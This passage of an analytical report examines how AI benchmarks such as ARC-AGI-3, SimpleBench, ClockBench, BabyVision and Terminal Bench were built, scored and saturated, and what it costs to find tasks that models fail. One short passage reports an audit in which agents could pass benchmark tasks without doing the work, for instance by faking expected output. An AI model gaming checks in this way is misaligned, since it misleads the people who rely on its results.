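OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every move and had to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When they kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result, but the explanation is plausible.

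Chollet largely accepted it. He ruled out harnesses that people build for the benchmark, but not general settings that any customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but thought this acceptable as long as the settings and costs were clear. An identical interface isn't necessarily neutral either, because a model that has learned to rely on its earlier reasoning will lose more when the harness discards it.

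ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, where effort made little difference. The 99.9% is the best of six single runs, but even the lowest score with the Provider Adapter would count as saturation.

The headline *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) overstates the harness's contribution. The Provider Adapter contains no hints about the games, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with similar settings. Most of the difference between that score and 99.9% probably comes from the newer model.

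That comparison isn't exact, because GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% is for public games and Astra's 99.9% is for hidden ones. ARC Prize's technical report describes the hidden games as much harder, but its testing policy describes the public ones as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores with the official harness, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones, fit the technical report better.

When a benchmark saturates also depends on how much a tester will spend. ARC Prize's policy caps the cost of each run at $10,000, and o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 within that limit. All twelve of Astra's published runs on ARC-AGI-3 exceeded it, costing between about $17,000 and $50,000. The 99.9% run cost roughly $340 for each of the 55 games, compared with $19 to $24 in basic fees for a human attempt. If the cap had been strictly enforced, ARC-AGI-3 would probably have taken longer to saturate.

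### How the scoring can make steady progress look sudden

ARC-AGI-3 squares a model's efficiency relative to people on each level, so a model that needs 100 moves where people need 10 scores 1%. A model that uses fewer moves than people gets a small, capped bonus.

To save money, ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times as many moves as the human baseline, so the lowest possible score for a completed level is 4%. In an official run, the model in this example would be stopped after 50 moves and score zero.

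Suppose that people finish a level in 10 moves, and each new model needs half as many moves as the one before it:

| Moves the model needs | Efficiency compared with people | Squared score | Score with the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0% |
| 40 | 25% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 20 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each model improves by the same proportion, but the first step adds about 6 points and the last adds 75. Someone who looked only at the scores might think progress had suddenly sped up.

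Later levels also count for more. In ARC Prize's example of a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the score and the last a third. A model that matched people's efficiency would score about 7% for completing one level, 20% for two, 40% for three, 67% for four and 100% for all five.

ARC Prize squares the efficiency to separate models that play almost as well as people from those that play much worse. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that without squaring, a model that needed twice as many moves as people would still get half the credit. Squaring also penalises models that find the answer by trying everything. ARC Prize gives early levels less weight because they are easy and a model can sometimes pass them by luck.

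But the squaring can't explain most of the real jump. Without it, Opus 4.6's 0.50% at launch would have been at most 2.5%, because the cut-off means that every completed level was done with at least a fifth of human efficiency. Opus 5's 30.2% would have been between about 30% and 55%, and Astra's 62.7% between about 63% and 79%. The upper limits of the two ranges are the square roots of the published scores, and all these figures ignore the bonus. A rise from under 3% in March to at least 30% in July would have looked abrupt with either formula.

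The jump probably has more to do with how models learn the games. ARC Prize found that frontier models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do. Before the launch, it had expected models to finish games eventually but to need many more moves than people. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. If understanding is close to all-or-nothing, a model that gets modestly better at working out rules could score higher on many games at once.

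### What a short life does to the cost

Discovery cost, as defined earlier, is the price of finding a failure once. Anyone who wants to keep measuring the gap between people and AI has to pay again when models stop failing those tasks. For them, the more useful figure is

$$\text{cost per month of use} = \frac{\text{cost of building the benchmark}}{\text{months before saturation}}$$

Basic fees for ARC-AGI-2's human testers were $59,000 to $77,000, or about $5,400 to $7,000 for each of the eleven months the benchmark was in use. For ARC-AGI-3, the fees were $56,000 to $68,000. If the Provider Adapter score counts, ARC-AGI-3 was in use for 5.3 months, at about $10,600 to $12,800 a month. The monthly cost then roughly doubled, even though the total fees didn't rise. If only the Standard harness counts, ARC-AGI-3 was still in use in September and its monthly cost was still falling.

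Testers' fees are only part of a benchmark's cost, and the whole cost has to be spread over the time the benchmark stays hard. Work on ARC-AGI-2 started in late 2021, so it took more than three years to prepare and stayed hard for less than one. Not all of that time went into building it, but the ratio shows how difficult it would be for a small foundation to always have a hard benchmark ready.

A benchmark that stays hard for a long time isn't necessarily useful throughout. When every model scores close to zero, there is little evidence of which is better, and language models scored that low on ARC-AGI-1 for about four years. The four models that ARC Prize tested for ARC-AGI-3's launch scored within half a point of each other. Its scores became informative only in July, and those obtained with the Provider Adapter were no longer informative by September.

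But cost per month of use would undervalue a benchmark on which scores stayed near zero for years and which then detected something important. ARC Prize claims that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark at the time to pinpoint when models began reasoning through unfamiliar problems. Knoop told TBPN that the foundation wants its benchmarks to be useful and doesn't try to make them last for the sake of it.

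### Why three lifetimes are weak evidence of a trend

The time each ARC-AGI version stayed hard fell from about 60 months to 11 and then to 5. Three different numbers in random order would be descending one time in six, so the pattern could be luck. The three times also depend on the same models and the same few companies, so they are less informative than three independent cases would be.

A bigger problem is that ARC Prize released the versions at different times. How long a benchmark lasts depends on how far ahead of the models it starts and how fast they improve. If Chollet had released all three versions in 2019 and AI had developed the same way, ARC-AGI-1 would still have lasted about five years, but ARC-AGI-2 would have lasted just over six and ARC-AGI-3 nearly seven. On this view, each version was harder for AI than the last, and the later ones lasted less time because they came out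 when models were already strong.

Launch scores don't show how far beyond models' abilities each version started, because a model that scores 0% might be close to solving the tasks or far from it. Models initially scored lower on ARC-AGI-3 than on ARC-AGI-2, but ARC-AGI-3 saturated faster with the Provider Adapter.

The effort to solve the benchmark also grew. The 2020 competition had $20,000 in prizes and 913 teams, while the 2024 competition had more than $1 million in prizes and 1,430 teams. ARC Prize knew of at least eight organisations, each with over $1 million in funding, that were trying to solve ARC-AGI-1 in 2024. By 2026, ARC Prize was offering over $2 million in prizes. If more people work on a benchmark, it should be solved sooner even if the tasks are just as hard for AI.

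But prize money probably isn't why the lifetimes got shorter. The number of teams barely changed from 2024 to 2025, and commercial models ended all three lifetimes. The effort big AI companies put into this kind of task matters more, but outsiders can't see it. The companies were paying attention, since ARC Prize announced in November 2025 that five frontier labs were sponsoring ARC-AGI-3's development. Under ARC Prize's policy, sponsors get no privileged access to the hidden tasks.

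### Training on similar tasks

The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that models have trained on puzzles like its own, which would partly explain their success on the first two versions. A developer could ask a model to invent new puzzles in the ARC format, solve them and check the answers automatically, then train it on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles. The hidden test puzzles would still be new to the model, but they might closely resemble ones it had seen.

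Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code, which is good evidence that the model had seen ARC data. The foundation thinks this happened either on purpose or by accident. The use of the colour code doesn't show how much the data improved the model's score.

Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained from scratch on ARC data alone. It has 75 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and training and testing took just over four hours on one graphics processor. The model solved about 76% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks, close to o3's 75.7% on the semi-private ones, which are harder. It scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. Specialised training can therefore produce a high score on ARC-AGI-1, but this experiment doesn't explain a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2. A large company could, however, do the same kind of training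 on a far greater scale.

ARC Prize argues in the ARC-AGI-3 report that models reason well only in areas where they have enough knowledge and where training can check their answers exactly. It says people don't have this limitation, so calling AI "jagged" is imprecise. Toner gives a similar explanation for why the unevenness could last. If ARC Prize is right, the life of a benchmark mostly measures how long developers take to cover a new format, and there may be many more formats to cover.

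Astra's result fits this account less well. Because the hidden games differ from the public ones, practising on the public games wouldn't be enough for a score of 99.9%, but training on a wide range of other puzzle games might be. Games that ARC Prize had no part in designing would be a better test. Claude Opus 5's earlier results show why they are needed, because it set a record on ARC-AGI-3 but did no better than its rivals on Witness.

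### How people read the September result

OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9%. ARC Prize called the result a "step-function change" in what frontier models can do, but declined to call Astra AGI. Chollet had used almost the same phrase about o3 in 2024, and ARC Prize later released two more benchmarks that were hard for AI. EconoTimes pointed out that OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economic work, and that the company had published no result for Astra on GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks.

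Ding and colleagues' CAPTCHA results support ARC Prize's caution. Two months after Astra scored almost perfectly on ARC-AGI-3, they reported that it still failed nearly half of their multi-frame puzzles. Both benchmarks consist of on-screen visual puzzles, so a model can saturate one format and still fail simpler tasks in a similar one.

### What ARC-AGI-4 could show

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it had already begun work on ARC-AGI-4 and planned a fifth version, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026). It hoped to release one a year for the next two years if AI progress justified it, but didn't commit to dates. In its testing policy, it still promises new versions "on a roughly annual basis", partly because the hidden tasks become less secret as more companies' models are tested on them. That schedule would suggest a launch of ARC-AGI-4 around March 2027.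 In its September post about Astra, ARC Prize mentioned self-improving AI and open-ended innovation as possible subjects, but gave no format or date.

A yearly release may be too slow. If models saturated every version in five months, ARC Prize would have no unsaturated ARC-AGI benchmark for the other seven months of each year. It could avoid such gaps by keeping finished versions in reserve, but it would have to pay for them earlier, and models might master them before anyone used them.

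If frontier models score near zero on ARC-AGI-4 at release, they will have failed at least one more task format. This would count against the view that the gap between people and models has closed everywhere, provided people find the tasks easy. It would be weak evidence that such formats are common, unless ARC Prize also reported how many formats it had tried and how long the search took.

Outsiders would also need human scores calculated in the same way as the AI scores. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on ARC-AGI-3's public games under the efficiency rule, far below the 100% that ARC Prize reports for people. If the average tester's score on ARC-AGI-4, calculated the same way, were 20%, the low AI scores would be weaker evidence that AI fails tasks people find easy.

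If ARC Prize tried to build such a benchmark and failed, that would be some evidence that the gap is closing. But the failure could also come from a lack of money or from ARC Prize's own rules, such as its ban on words and familiar symbols. The evidence would be much stronger if ARC Prize published the formats it had rejected and most of them had failed because models solved them at once. If most had failed because people found them confusing, that would suggest instead that the designers could no longer make tasks hard for AI without also making them hard for people.

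## Construction records of other benchmarks

ARC Prize bans words and familiar symbols from its games, so the trouble it has thinking of new games may not be typical. Other teams have built benchmarks of tasks that people find easy under looser rules. Four of these, GAIA, SimpleBench, ClockBench and BabyVision, have a human score and some record of how the tasks were created.

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) tests AI assistants on questions that mostly involve looking things up, such as how many patients enrolled in a particular acne trial, which anyone can find on a US government website. SimpleBench consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, some of them trick questions. ClockBench shows pictures of analogue clocks and asks for the time. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has visual puzzles for young children, such as following one line through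 a tangle. Chen, Xie and colleagues tested it on adults and children as well as on models.

| Benchmark | Questions | Who set the human score | Human score | Early AI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, 2023 | 466 | The annotators who checked the questions | 92% | 15% |
| SimpleBench, 2024 | 213 | 9 people, who each saw some of the questions | 83.7% | 41.7% |
| ClockBench, 2025 | 720, about 180 clocks | 5 people | 89.1% | 13.3% |
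| BabyVision, 2026 | 388 | 16 adults | 94.1% | 49.7% |

None of these groups is a good sample of the public. The BabyVision adults all had university degrees, as did nearly all of GAIA's annotators. BabyVision has better evidence that its puzzles are easy, because Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of them to 80 children at one school. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best model they tested, scored above the average three-year-old but about 20 points below the six-year-olds.

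GAIA's questions also fit only a loose definition of "easy", but for a different reason. Mialon and colleagues describe them as conceptually simple but potentially tedious, and people took about 6 minutes on the simplest questions and 17 on the most complex.

### Whether the builders selected for failure

If a benchmark's builders picked tasks because models failed them, a low AI score at launch is not good evidence that failures were common. Suppose two models each miss 30% of questions, and each correctly answers half of the questions the other misses. If the builders keep only the questions the first model misses, the first scores 0% and the second scores 50%, even though they are equally good.

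Mialon and colleagues don't seem to have selected GAIA's questions in this way. They wrote some questions themselves and gave them as examples to paid annotators, who wrote more. Two other annotators then answered each question independently, and the team kept it if both answers matched the writer's. About 68% of the questions were good as first written. The team repaired or removed the rest, often because of ambiguities the writer hadn't noticed, such as not specifying which version of a web page to use. A question took about two hours of annotator time, including checks and repairs.

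GPT-4, with plugins that the researchers chose by hand for each question, failed 85% of the finished set. At 2 hours of work per question, each failure took about 2.4 hours to produce. If a later model answered 90% of such questions correctly, each failure would take 20 hours.

BabyVision's procedure didn't filter out puzzles that models could solve either. Chen and colleagues consulted textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development, and chose 22 types of puzzle. They picked four or five sample images for each type and searched the web for similar ones, collecting about 4,000 candidates. Annotators discarded images that relied on reading or cultural knowledge, and wrote a question, an answer and a worked solution for each usable one. Two experts then had to independently confirm that each answer was right and unambiguous.

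After this, 388 questions remained, about one for every ten images. Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed half of these questions, so each failure took two questions, or about 20 candidate images. The images dropped out for reasons unrelated to AI performance, so the low yield of questions isn't evidence that AI failures were scarce. The team used the same process on a wider range of sources to make 1,400 more questions for training.

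This is close to the test proposed earlier of whether the gap is closing everywhere, which was to choose formats before trying any model on them. The best model scored below the adults on all 22 types of puzzle, and the smallest gap was almost 17 percentage points. Chen and colleagues may have favoured puzzles they expected models to fail. The models also date from 2025, so newer ones may do much better. But at the start of 2026, a team could still take puzzles like those in children's books and expect the best model to get about half of them wrong.

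The SimpleBench questions, by contrast, were meant to be hard for the models of the time, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Philip of AI Explained, who wrote the questions, keeps them private and had people with PhDs in several fields vet them, according to SimpleBench. Scores would have risen somewhat since then even without better models, for the same reason that the second model in the example scored 50%.

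### Trick questions and clocks over time

OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% on SimpleBench in 2024. The SimpleBench leaderboard listed Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 76.4% in November 2025 and Claude Fable at 81.9% by June 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 has since reached 86.6%, just above the human score of 83.7%, according to Tabbit's summary of the leaderboard.

The share of wrong answers therefore fell from 58.3% to 13.4%. At those rates, finding one model failure would have taken an average of 1.7 similar questions in 2024 and would take 7.5 now. The true increase could be smaller, because the early questions were chosen to be hard for models. It could also be larger if models tend to miss the same questions as people, who got 16% wrong, because few of the remaining model failures would then be on questions that people find easy.

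It isn't certain that models have caught up with people on SimpleBench, since the human score comes from only nine participants. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of nine would have a standard error of about 3 points, roughly the size of Fable 5.1's lead. According to an early version of the website, people could score above 90%, and if that is right, models are still behind.

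Models have improved on clocks too, but from a much lower starting point. Alek Safar designed 36 clock faces from scratch, with different numerals and orientations, and used them to make 180 clocks with four questions each. The best of the 11 models he tested in September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13.3%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. A few months later, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* put the best model at 39.4%. *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026) reports from Stanford's AI Index that GPT-5.4 had reached 50.6% by April 2026, compared with about 90% for people. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the leading models at the time, came last.

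Letting a model reason for longer doesn't seem to help it read clocks. On ClockBench, the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL scored 39.4% and the version that reasons before answering scored 14.4%. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8% and GPT-5 Pro 11.1%. On BabyVision, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL did only slightly better than the ordinary one, 22.2% to 19.5%. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from longer reasoning, so this could partly explain why clocks stayed hard.

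Some of the failures on ClockBench presumably come from the unusual clock faces Safar chose, and a test with ordinary kitchen clocks might have found fewer. The Decoder mentions an earlier study in which GPT-4o scored 54.8% on a set of tasks that included reading clocks and gauges.

Like the tangled loops discussed earlier, ClockBench's 720 questions all show the same kind of failure, and a developer could easily draw millions more clocks for training.

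### Images, words and physical action

By autumn 2026, models scored about as well as people on SimpleBench's written questions, but in the most recent comparisons they were still well behind people on images. In April they misread about half of Safar's clocks, and in November GPT-6 Astra failed nearly half of the multi-frame CAPTCHAs that Ding and colleagues made. Together, these results suggest that failures are cheaper to find with images than with text, though the tests also differ in many other ways.

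The type of image puzzle matters a great deal. The table shows some of BabyVision's results, taking the best model for each type.

| Puzzle | Adults | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Count the blocks in a 3D pile | 100% | 20.5% |
| Find the matching shape | 80% | 26.5% |
| Trace lines to see what connects to what | 89.5% | 31.6% |
| Continue a pattern that rotates | 100% | 70.0% |
| Observe lines and curves that cross | 100% | 83.3% |

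Each type has only about 18 questions, so small differences in score mean little. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 83.3% on one of the two line-tracing puzzles and 13.2% on the other, so "can't follow lines" would be too broad a description of its weakness.

Chen and colleagues think models turn a picture into something like a verbal description and lose detail. A person compares two shapes directly, while a model lists features such as "a protrusion on the left" and picks the wrong piece. This would explain why models do better when a puzzle has a rule that is easy to put into words, such as turning by the same amount each time.

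If Chen and colleagues' explanation were complete, a model that could draw its answer might do better. They tested three image generators, which had to mark the solution on the picture. The best scored 18.3%, and none solved any of the mazes. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because image generators have other weaknesses and may have understood the mazes but drawn the paths badly.

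Physical tasks are harder to compare because there is no similar set with human scores. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that robots still struggle in unstructured environments, with self-driving cars as a notable exception. Failures are therefore probably very common, but they aren't cheap to find because someone has to build or rent a robot, set up the task and reset it after every attempt.

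Finding a failure can cost more in a format where AI usually fails than in one where it rarely does. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a robot trial costs $100 and the AI fails four times in five. Each failure then costs $125, not counting the cost of checking it. A text question that costs $2 to write and test would cost the same per failure if models missed only about one in 60.

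### Quick for a person, hard for an agent

Another kind of easy task is office work that takes an employee a few minutes but requires several programs. *CFAgentBench* (Srivastava, 2026) tests AI agents on the finances of a construction company, using simulated versions of its accounting, payroll, email and banking software. Three models tried 40 tasks, five times each, and each task had a rating for how long it would take a person.

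The tasks with the shortest rating, under five minutes, were the hardest for all three:

| Model | Attempts passed, all 40 tasks | Attempts passed, five quickest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 67% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 45% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54% | 0% |

Each of the three models failed each of the five quick tasks at least once, but all three passed every attempt at checking certified payroll forms, which sounds at least as demanding.

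This result is suggestive but limited. In all five quick tasks, the agent has to put a payment on hold because of a subcontractor's certificate of insurance, so a single misunderstanding could explain every failure. The times are also Srivastava's estimates for whole families of tasks, and nobody timed people doing them. People without experience in construction finance might not know what to do, in which case the tasks wouldn't count as human-easy in the sense used here.

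The biggest limitation is that all three models were well behind the frontier by June 2026. They are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Srivastava acknowledges that a frontier model might pass everything, and he estimates that running the same test on Claude Opus 4.8 would cost about $57.

The experiment's 600 runs cost $5.14 in total, or less than a cent each. Almost all of the effort went into the set-up: building 35 simulated applications and writing tasks with answers that a program could check.

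Srivastava also found a failure caused by the test's interface. In an early version, agents had to call every tool through one general command. One model adapted, but another kept calling the tools by their own names and scored near zero. Giving each tool its own command fixed the problem. Without that fix, someone looking for tasks that models fail could have recorded dozens of failures that had nothing to do with finance.

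### Questions that only experts can write

Many benchmark builders have given up on easy tasks and turned to specialists. Humanity's Last Exam, released in early 2025, has questions at graduate level and above. According to a University of Sydney article (2026), nearly 1,000 experts contributed, and the organisers rejected any question that an AI model could answer. Largely because of this filter, GPT-4o scored only 2.7% at launch and o1 scored only 8%.

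The submission record is more informative than the scores. By Live Science's figures, given earlier, experts writing for Humanity's Last Exam made more than five attempts for each question that the models failed, and about 28 for each question in the final set. GAIA's annotators needed at most 1.5 drafts per finished question, and GPT-4 failed most of the finished questions. BabyVision's makers needed two finished questions for each one that Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed, although that model was much stronger than those used to filter Humanity's Last Exam.

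The comparison isn't exact, because Humanity's Last Exam required several models to fail each question, while the BabyVision figure is for one model. GAIA's drafts also took much longer to prepare than a quick attempt typed into a website might take. Still, the figures don't support the idea that builders went to experts because experts could more easily find questions that models fail.

Expert questions don't necessarily stay hard for longer, either. The mathematics problems in FrontierMath take specialists hours to days to solve. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 31.3% of Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest level. Nine months later, in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI announced a score of 98%.

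The time it takes to solve a FrontierMath problem is also a poor guide to the time it takes to write one, since an author can start from a result they already know. It is a better guide to the time needed for checking, because a reviewer who doesn't see the author's solution also has to spend those hours or days solving the problem. Far fewer people are qualified to do this than to check the time shown on a clock.

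Humanity's Last Exam has lasted longer. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% with tools and GPT-6 Astra 57.2%, according to Vellum, a software company. The exam covers many subjects, so developers can't concentrate on one of them. Some of the remaining errors may also come from mistakes in the answer key.

Marro and colleagues think this way of making benchmarks is reaching its limit. Their main example is mathematics, where builders went from school arithmetic to competition problems and then to research questions within about five years. Each new benchmark needed rarer expertise to write and more effort to check, and models mastered it faster. If this continues, people will no longer be able to supply correct answers, judge the models' solutions or write questions that separate the best models. They call this the post-comprehension regime.

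Their proposed solution is to have models write questions for each other and look for errors in each other's answers. People would only settle narrow disputes, such as whether a counterexample really refutes one step of a proof. They estimate the ability of each model with a formula similar to the one behind AdvScore:

$$\text{chance of a correct answer} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta-\alpha-\delta)}}$$

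Here $\beta$ is the strength of the model answering, $\alpha$ is the author's skill at writing questions that others fail, and $\delta$ is how much harder this question is than the author's usual ones. If $\beta$ rises by 1 and $\alpha$ stays the same, the odds of a failure fall by a factor of about 2.7, but if $\alpha$ also rises by 1, the odds don't change.

Marro and colleagues use this formula with models as question writers, but it does not require the writers to be models. It could also be applied to human searchers over several years to separate improvements in searching from improvements in models, which few of the records discussed so far can do. The same people would have to write questions for both old and new models.

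### Whether the move to experts means that easy failures have run out

The argument that benchmarks need ever scarcer experts assumes that a task has to be harder for people to be harder for AI, which is true in mathematics but not everywhere. Mialon and colleagues rejected this assumption in 2023, when they chose simple questions because models were already passing professional exams. GPT-6 Astra's scores are a more recent counterexample. It solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest level but only 52.0% of the multi-frame CAPTCHAs, which people can write and solve without a mathematics degree.

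Marro and colleagues do have good evidence about easy mathematics. School arithmetic problems were a serious test for language models in 2021, but about three years later Gemini 1.5 Pro answered over 90% of them correctly, so primary school problems can hardly separate today's best models. SimpleBench provides similar evidence for everyday reasoning in text. The move to experts is therefore some evidence that failures on easy tasks have become scarce in the formats that benchmark builders had been using, mostly written questions.

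In February 2026, Marro and colleagues warned that people could no longer reliably write hard questions, but their warning is much weaker evidence about other formats. A month earlier, Chen and colleagues had published 388 visual puzzles at a child's level that the best model failed half the time. Visual puzzles also avoid most of the problems that Marro and colleagues list, because any adult can write one, answer it and see whether a model got it wrong.

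Benchmark builders who turned to experts in 2024 and 2025 weren't forced to by a shortage of easy tasks that models failed. The few remaining weaknesses in vision may not matter much, because developers may fix them once they decide to, and the rapid improvement on clocks is consistent with this. But such fixes would affect only how long the failures last.

### Failures that builders leave out on purpose

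Benchmark builders often want tasks whose solutions are valuable. Ivan Bercovich reviews tasks for Terminal Bench, a benchmark in which AI agents do computing work by typing commands. In *Good Benchmarks* (2026), he says that a good task mirrors something a person is paid to do, and that being an interesting puzzle isn't enough. He adds that a task shouldn't be hard for the best models "because they can't spell 'strawberry.'"

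Bercovich is thinking mainly of tasks that models fail for trivial reasons, such as putting a dollar sign in a field that should contain only a number. These are real failures on easy tasks, so any count of such failures would have to include them. He leaves them out because they measure attention to format, while Terminal Bench is meant to measure engineering skill.

The newest version of Terminal Bench goes further and treats a task as too easy if an average undergraduate could solve it in under a few days, according to a rule quoted in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026). That rule would exclude every task this report describes as easy. Bercovich also reports that agents can get completely stuck on things people find straightforward. GPT-5, for example, tended to edit files with nano, a basic text editor, but couldn't use it once it was open. That failure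 would count as a success in a search for easy tasks that models fail, but it wasn't useful for Terminal Bench.

GAIA's annotators followed a milder version of the same rule, under which an assistant had to be a real help with each question. People don't need help reading a clock or finding the odd shape in a row, so such tasks would not qualify. Humanity's First Exam did the opposite and kept questions on which a failure would look absurd. The same failures could therefore be common in one benchmark and absent from another, depending on what the builders were looking for.

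Tasks can also drop out for practical reasons. The Terminal Bench task that Bercovich spent the most time on required an agent to install Windows XP inside a simulated computer. It was not included in the official set because it took too long to run. If a count of rejected tasks doesn't record the reasons, readers can't distinguish a task like this from one that models had solved.

Hard professional tasks still take a lot of work to build. Bercovich says some have taken an author and a reviewer well over forty hours between them, spread over months. Terminal Bench's contributors spent thousands of hours on hundreds of tasks. Tasks also need to be harder as models improve, and many that seemed reasonable for the second version would now be too easy.

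Part of that time goes to rejecting tasks that only appear difficult. Authors often start with a task that a model can do and remove parts of the instructions until it fails. The task is then hard only because the instructions no longer specify what is wanted. Bercovich has also seen tasks go from very hard to very easy after someone fixed a bug in them. Both kinds of task are examples of the faulty candidates in the earlier cost calculation.

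Errors in the other direction hide failures, because an agent may get credit for a task it can't do. Bercovich cites an audit of five public benchmarks of this type, in which over 15% of the tasks let an agent pass without doing the work, for instance by faking the expected output.

A fairer test of scarcity would allow as many hours to search for easy tasks as for professional ones. Suppose a team spent 40 hours looking for tasks that most adults can do and a frontier model can't. At GAIA's rate of two hours per finished question, the team would produce 20 questions. If the model failed half of them, as Gemini 3 Pro Preview did on BabyVision, the team would find ten failures in the time it takes to make one demanding Terminal Bench task. If the model failed only 2% to 4%, as the best models did on single tries at Humanity's First Exam, the team would probably find none.

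## Searches by skilled adversaries and by machines

Benchmark builders want tasks that will still be useful next year, but other searchers only want to make a model fail, and some are very good at it. These searchers include critics who post embarrassing answers, questioners in Turing tests, and programs trained to beat other programs. For most of these searches, records of the cost are poor.

### Posted failures and how long they lasted

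In January 2020, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, posted a list of simple prompts that OpenAI's GPT-2 had completed badly. When a prompt put two trophies on a table and then added another, the model gave the total as five. That August, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a second set, which tested GPT-3. In one prompt, somebody adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with the drinker's death.

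In *My Bet* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander retested some of these prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. He thought that bigger models would fix most such mistakes. The next year, the forum post *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported GPT-4's results on the same prompts. Alexander also bet a reader $100 that by June 2025 AI would be able to draw at least three of five odd scenes correctly, including a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. He described the outcome in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025).

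| Failures | First recorded | Early retest | Later retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 prompts that GPT-2 failed | January 2020 | Newer GPT-3, June 2022: 5 to 7 right | GPT-4, 2023: all right |
| 6 prompts that GPT-3 failed | August 2020 | Newer GPT-3, June 2022: 4.5 right | GPT-4, 2023: all right |
| 5 image prompts | June 2022 | Google Imagen, September 2022: 1 right | GPT-4o, June 2025: all right |

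Every failure in the table disappeared within a little over three years. The image bet was lenient, since a model passed a prompt if at least one of ten pictures was right. A model that drew a scene correctly only 20% of the time would pass that prompt 89% of the time. But Alexander reports that GPT-4o got all five scenes right on the first try.

His 2022 retest is weaker evidence because he tried only prompts that the older model had failed, so he could see improvement but not decline. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, reran the whole GPT-3 set of about 80 prompts, including those the old model had got right. The success rate rose only from 45% to 50%, which could easily be chance. In 2020 GPT-3 correctly counted the frogs on a log after two left and three joined, but in 2022 it got the number wrong. They did find that the newer model gave fewer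 bizarre answers and made subtler mistakes.

A model with a 50% chance of getting each prompt right would get at least four of six right about a third of the time, so Alexander's second result could have been luck. The same model would get 15 out of 15 right only about once in 33,000 attempts, so luck can't explain GPT-4's perfect score. Training on the published prompts might explain it. One commenter on the forum post suspected this, but another reworded a couple of the prompts and GPT-4 still got them right.

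### Whether critics kept finding new failures

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find plenty of failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting full access to it. Alexander agreed that they could, so he declined the bet in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*. He gave a 66% chance that, before 2030, someone would release a language model that makes few or no embarrassing mistakes in practical reasoning, perhaps one that can beat a ten-year-old.

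Marcus thought the failures came from a missing model of the world, which more data would not supply. But Alexander thought that people's own models of the world are built out of pattern-matching, and he asked a five-year-old the same questions. She got 73% right, compared with GPT-3's 63%. One child is a tiny sample, but if most five-year-olds did about as well, the prompts would be a poor test of common sense.

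Marcus also allowed that he and Davis might find "fewer absolute howlers per attempt" with GPT-4, and that breaking it might take three paragraphs where one had been enough. If so, the fooling rate would fall and each candidate would take more work to write. Testing this prediction would have required counting attempts on both models.

In 2025, after Alexander declared victory in the image bet, Marcus came closer to giving the time a search takes in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He found half a dozen new failures in GPT-4o's pictures in less than an hour, an average of under ten minutes each. In one, he asked for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person and a bear with three heads, and the model got it wrong four times in a row. Alexander had also found a failure, with a prompt about a fox, a raven, a basketball and a newspaper headline.

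Marcus predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, and wrote that they would be much harder to find once AI was really general. Like Kamradt, he treats the difficulty of finding them as a sign of how general AI is.

Marcus's figure is closer to Schechter's lowest price than to an average, because he has years of practice and already knew that GPT-4o struggled with parts and wholes. Most of the failures he found were variations on that weakness. Nobody else checked them, and nobody asked ordinary people to draw the scenes, although a person could presumably draw a three-headed bear as a stick figure. Someone could repeat the search with a newer image model and time it.

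### Two widely shared failures of 2026

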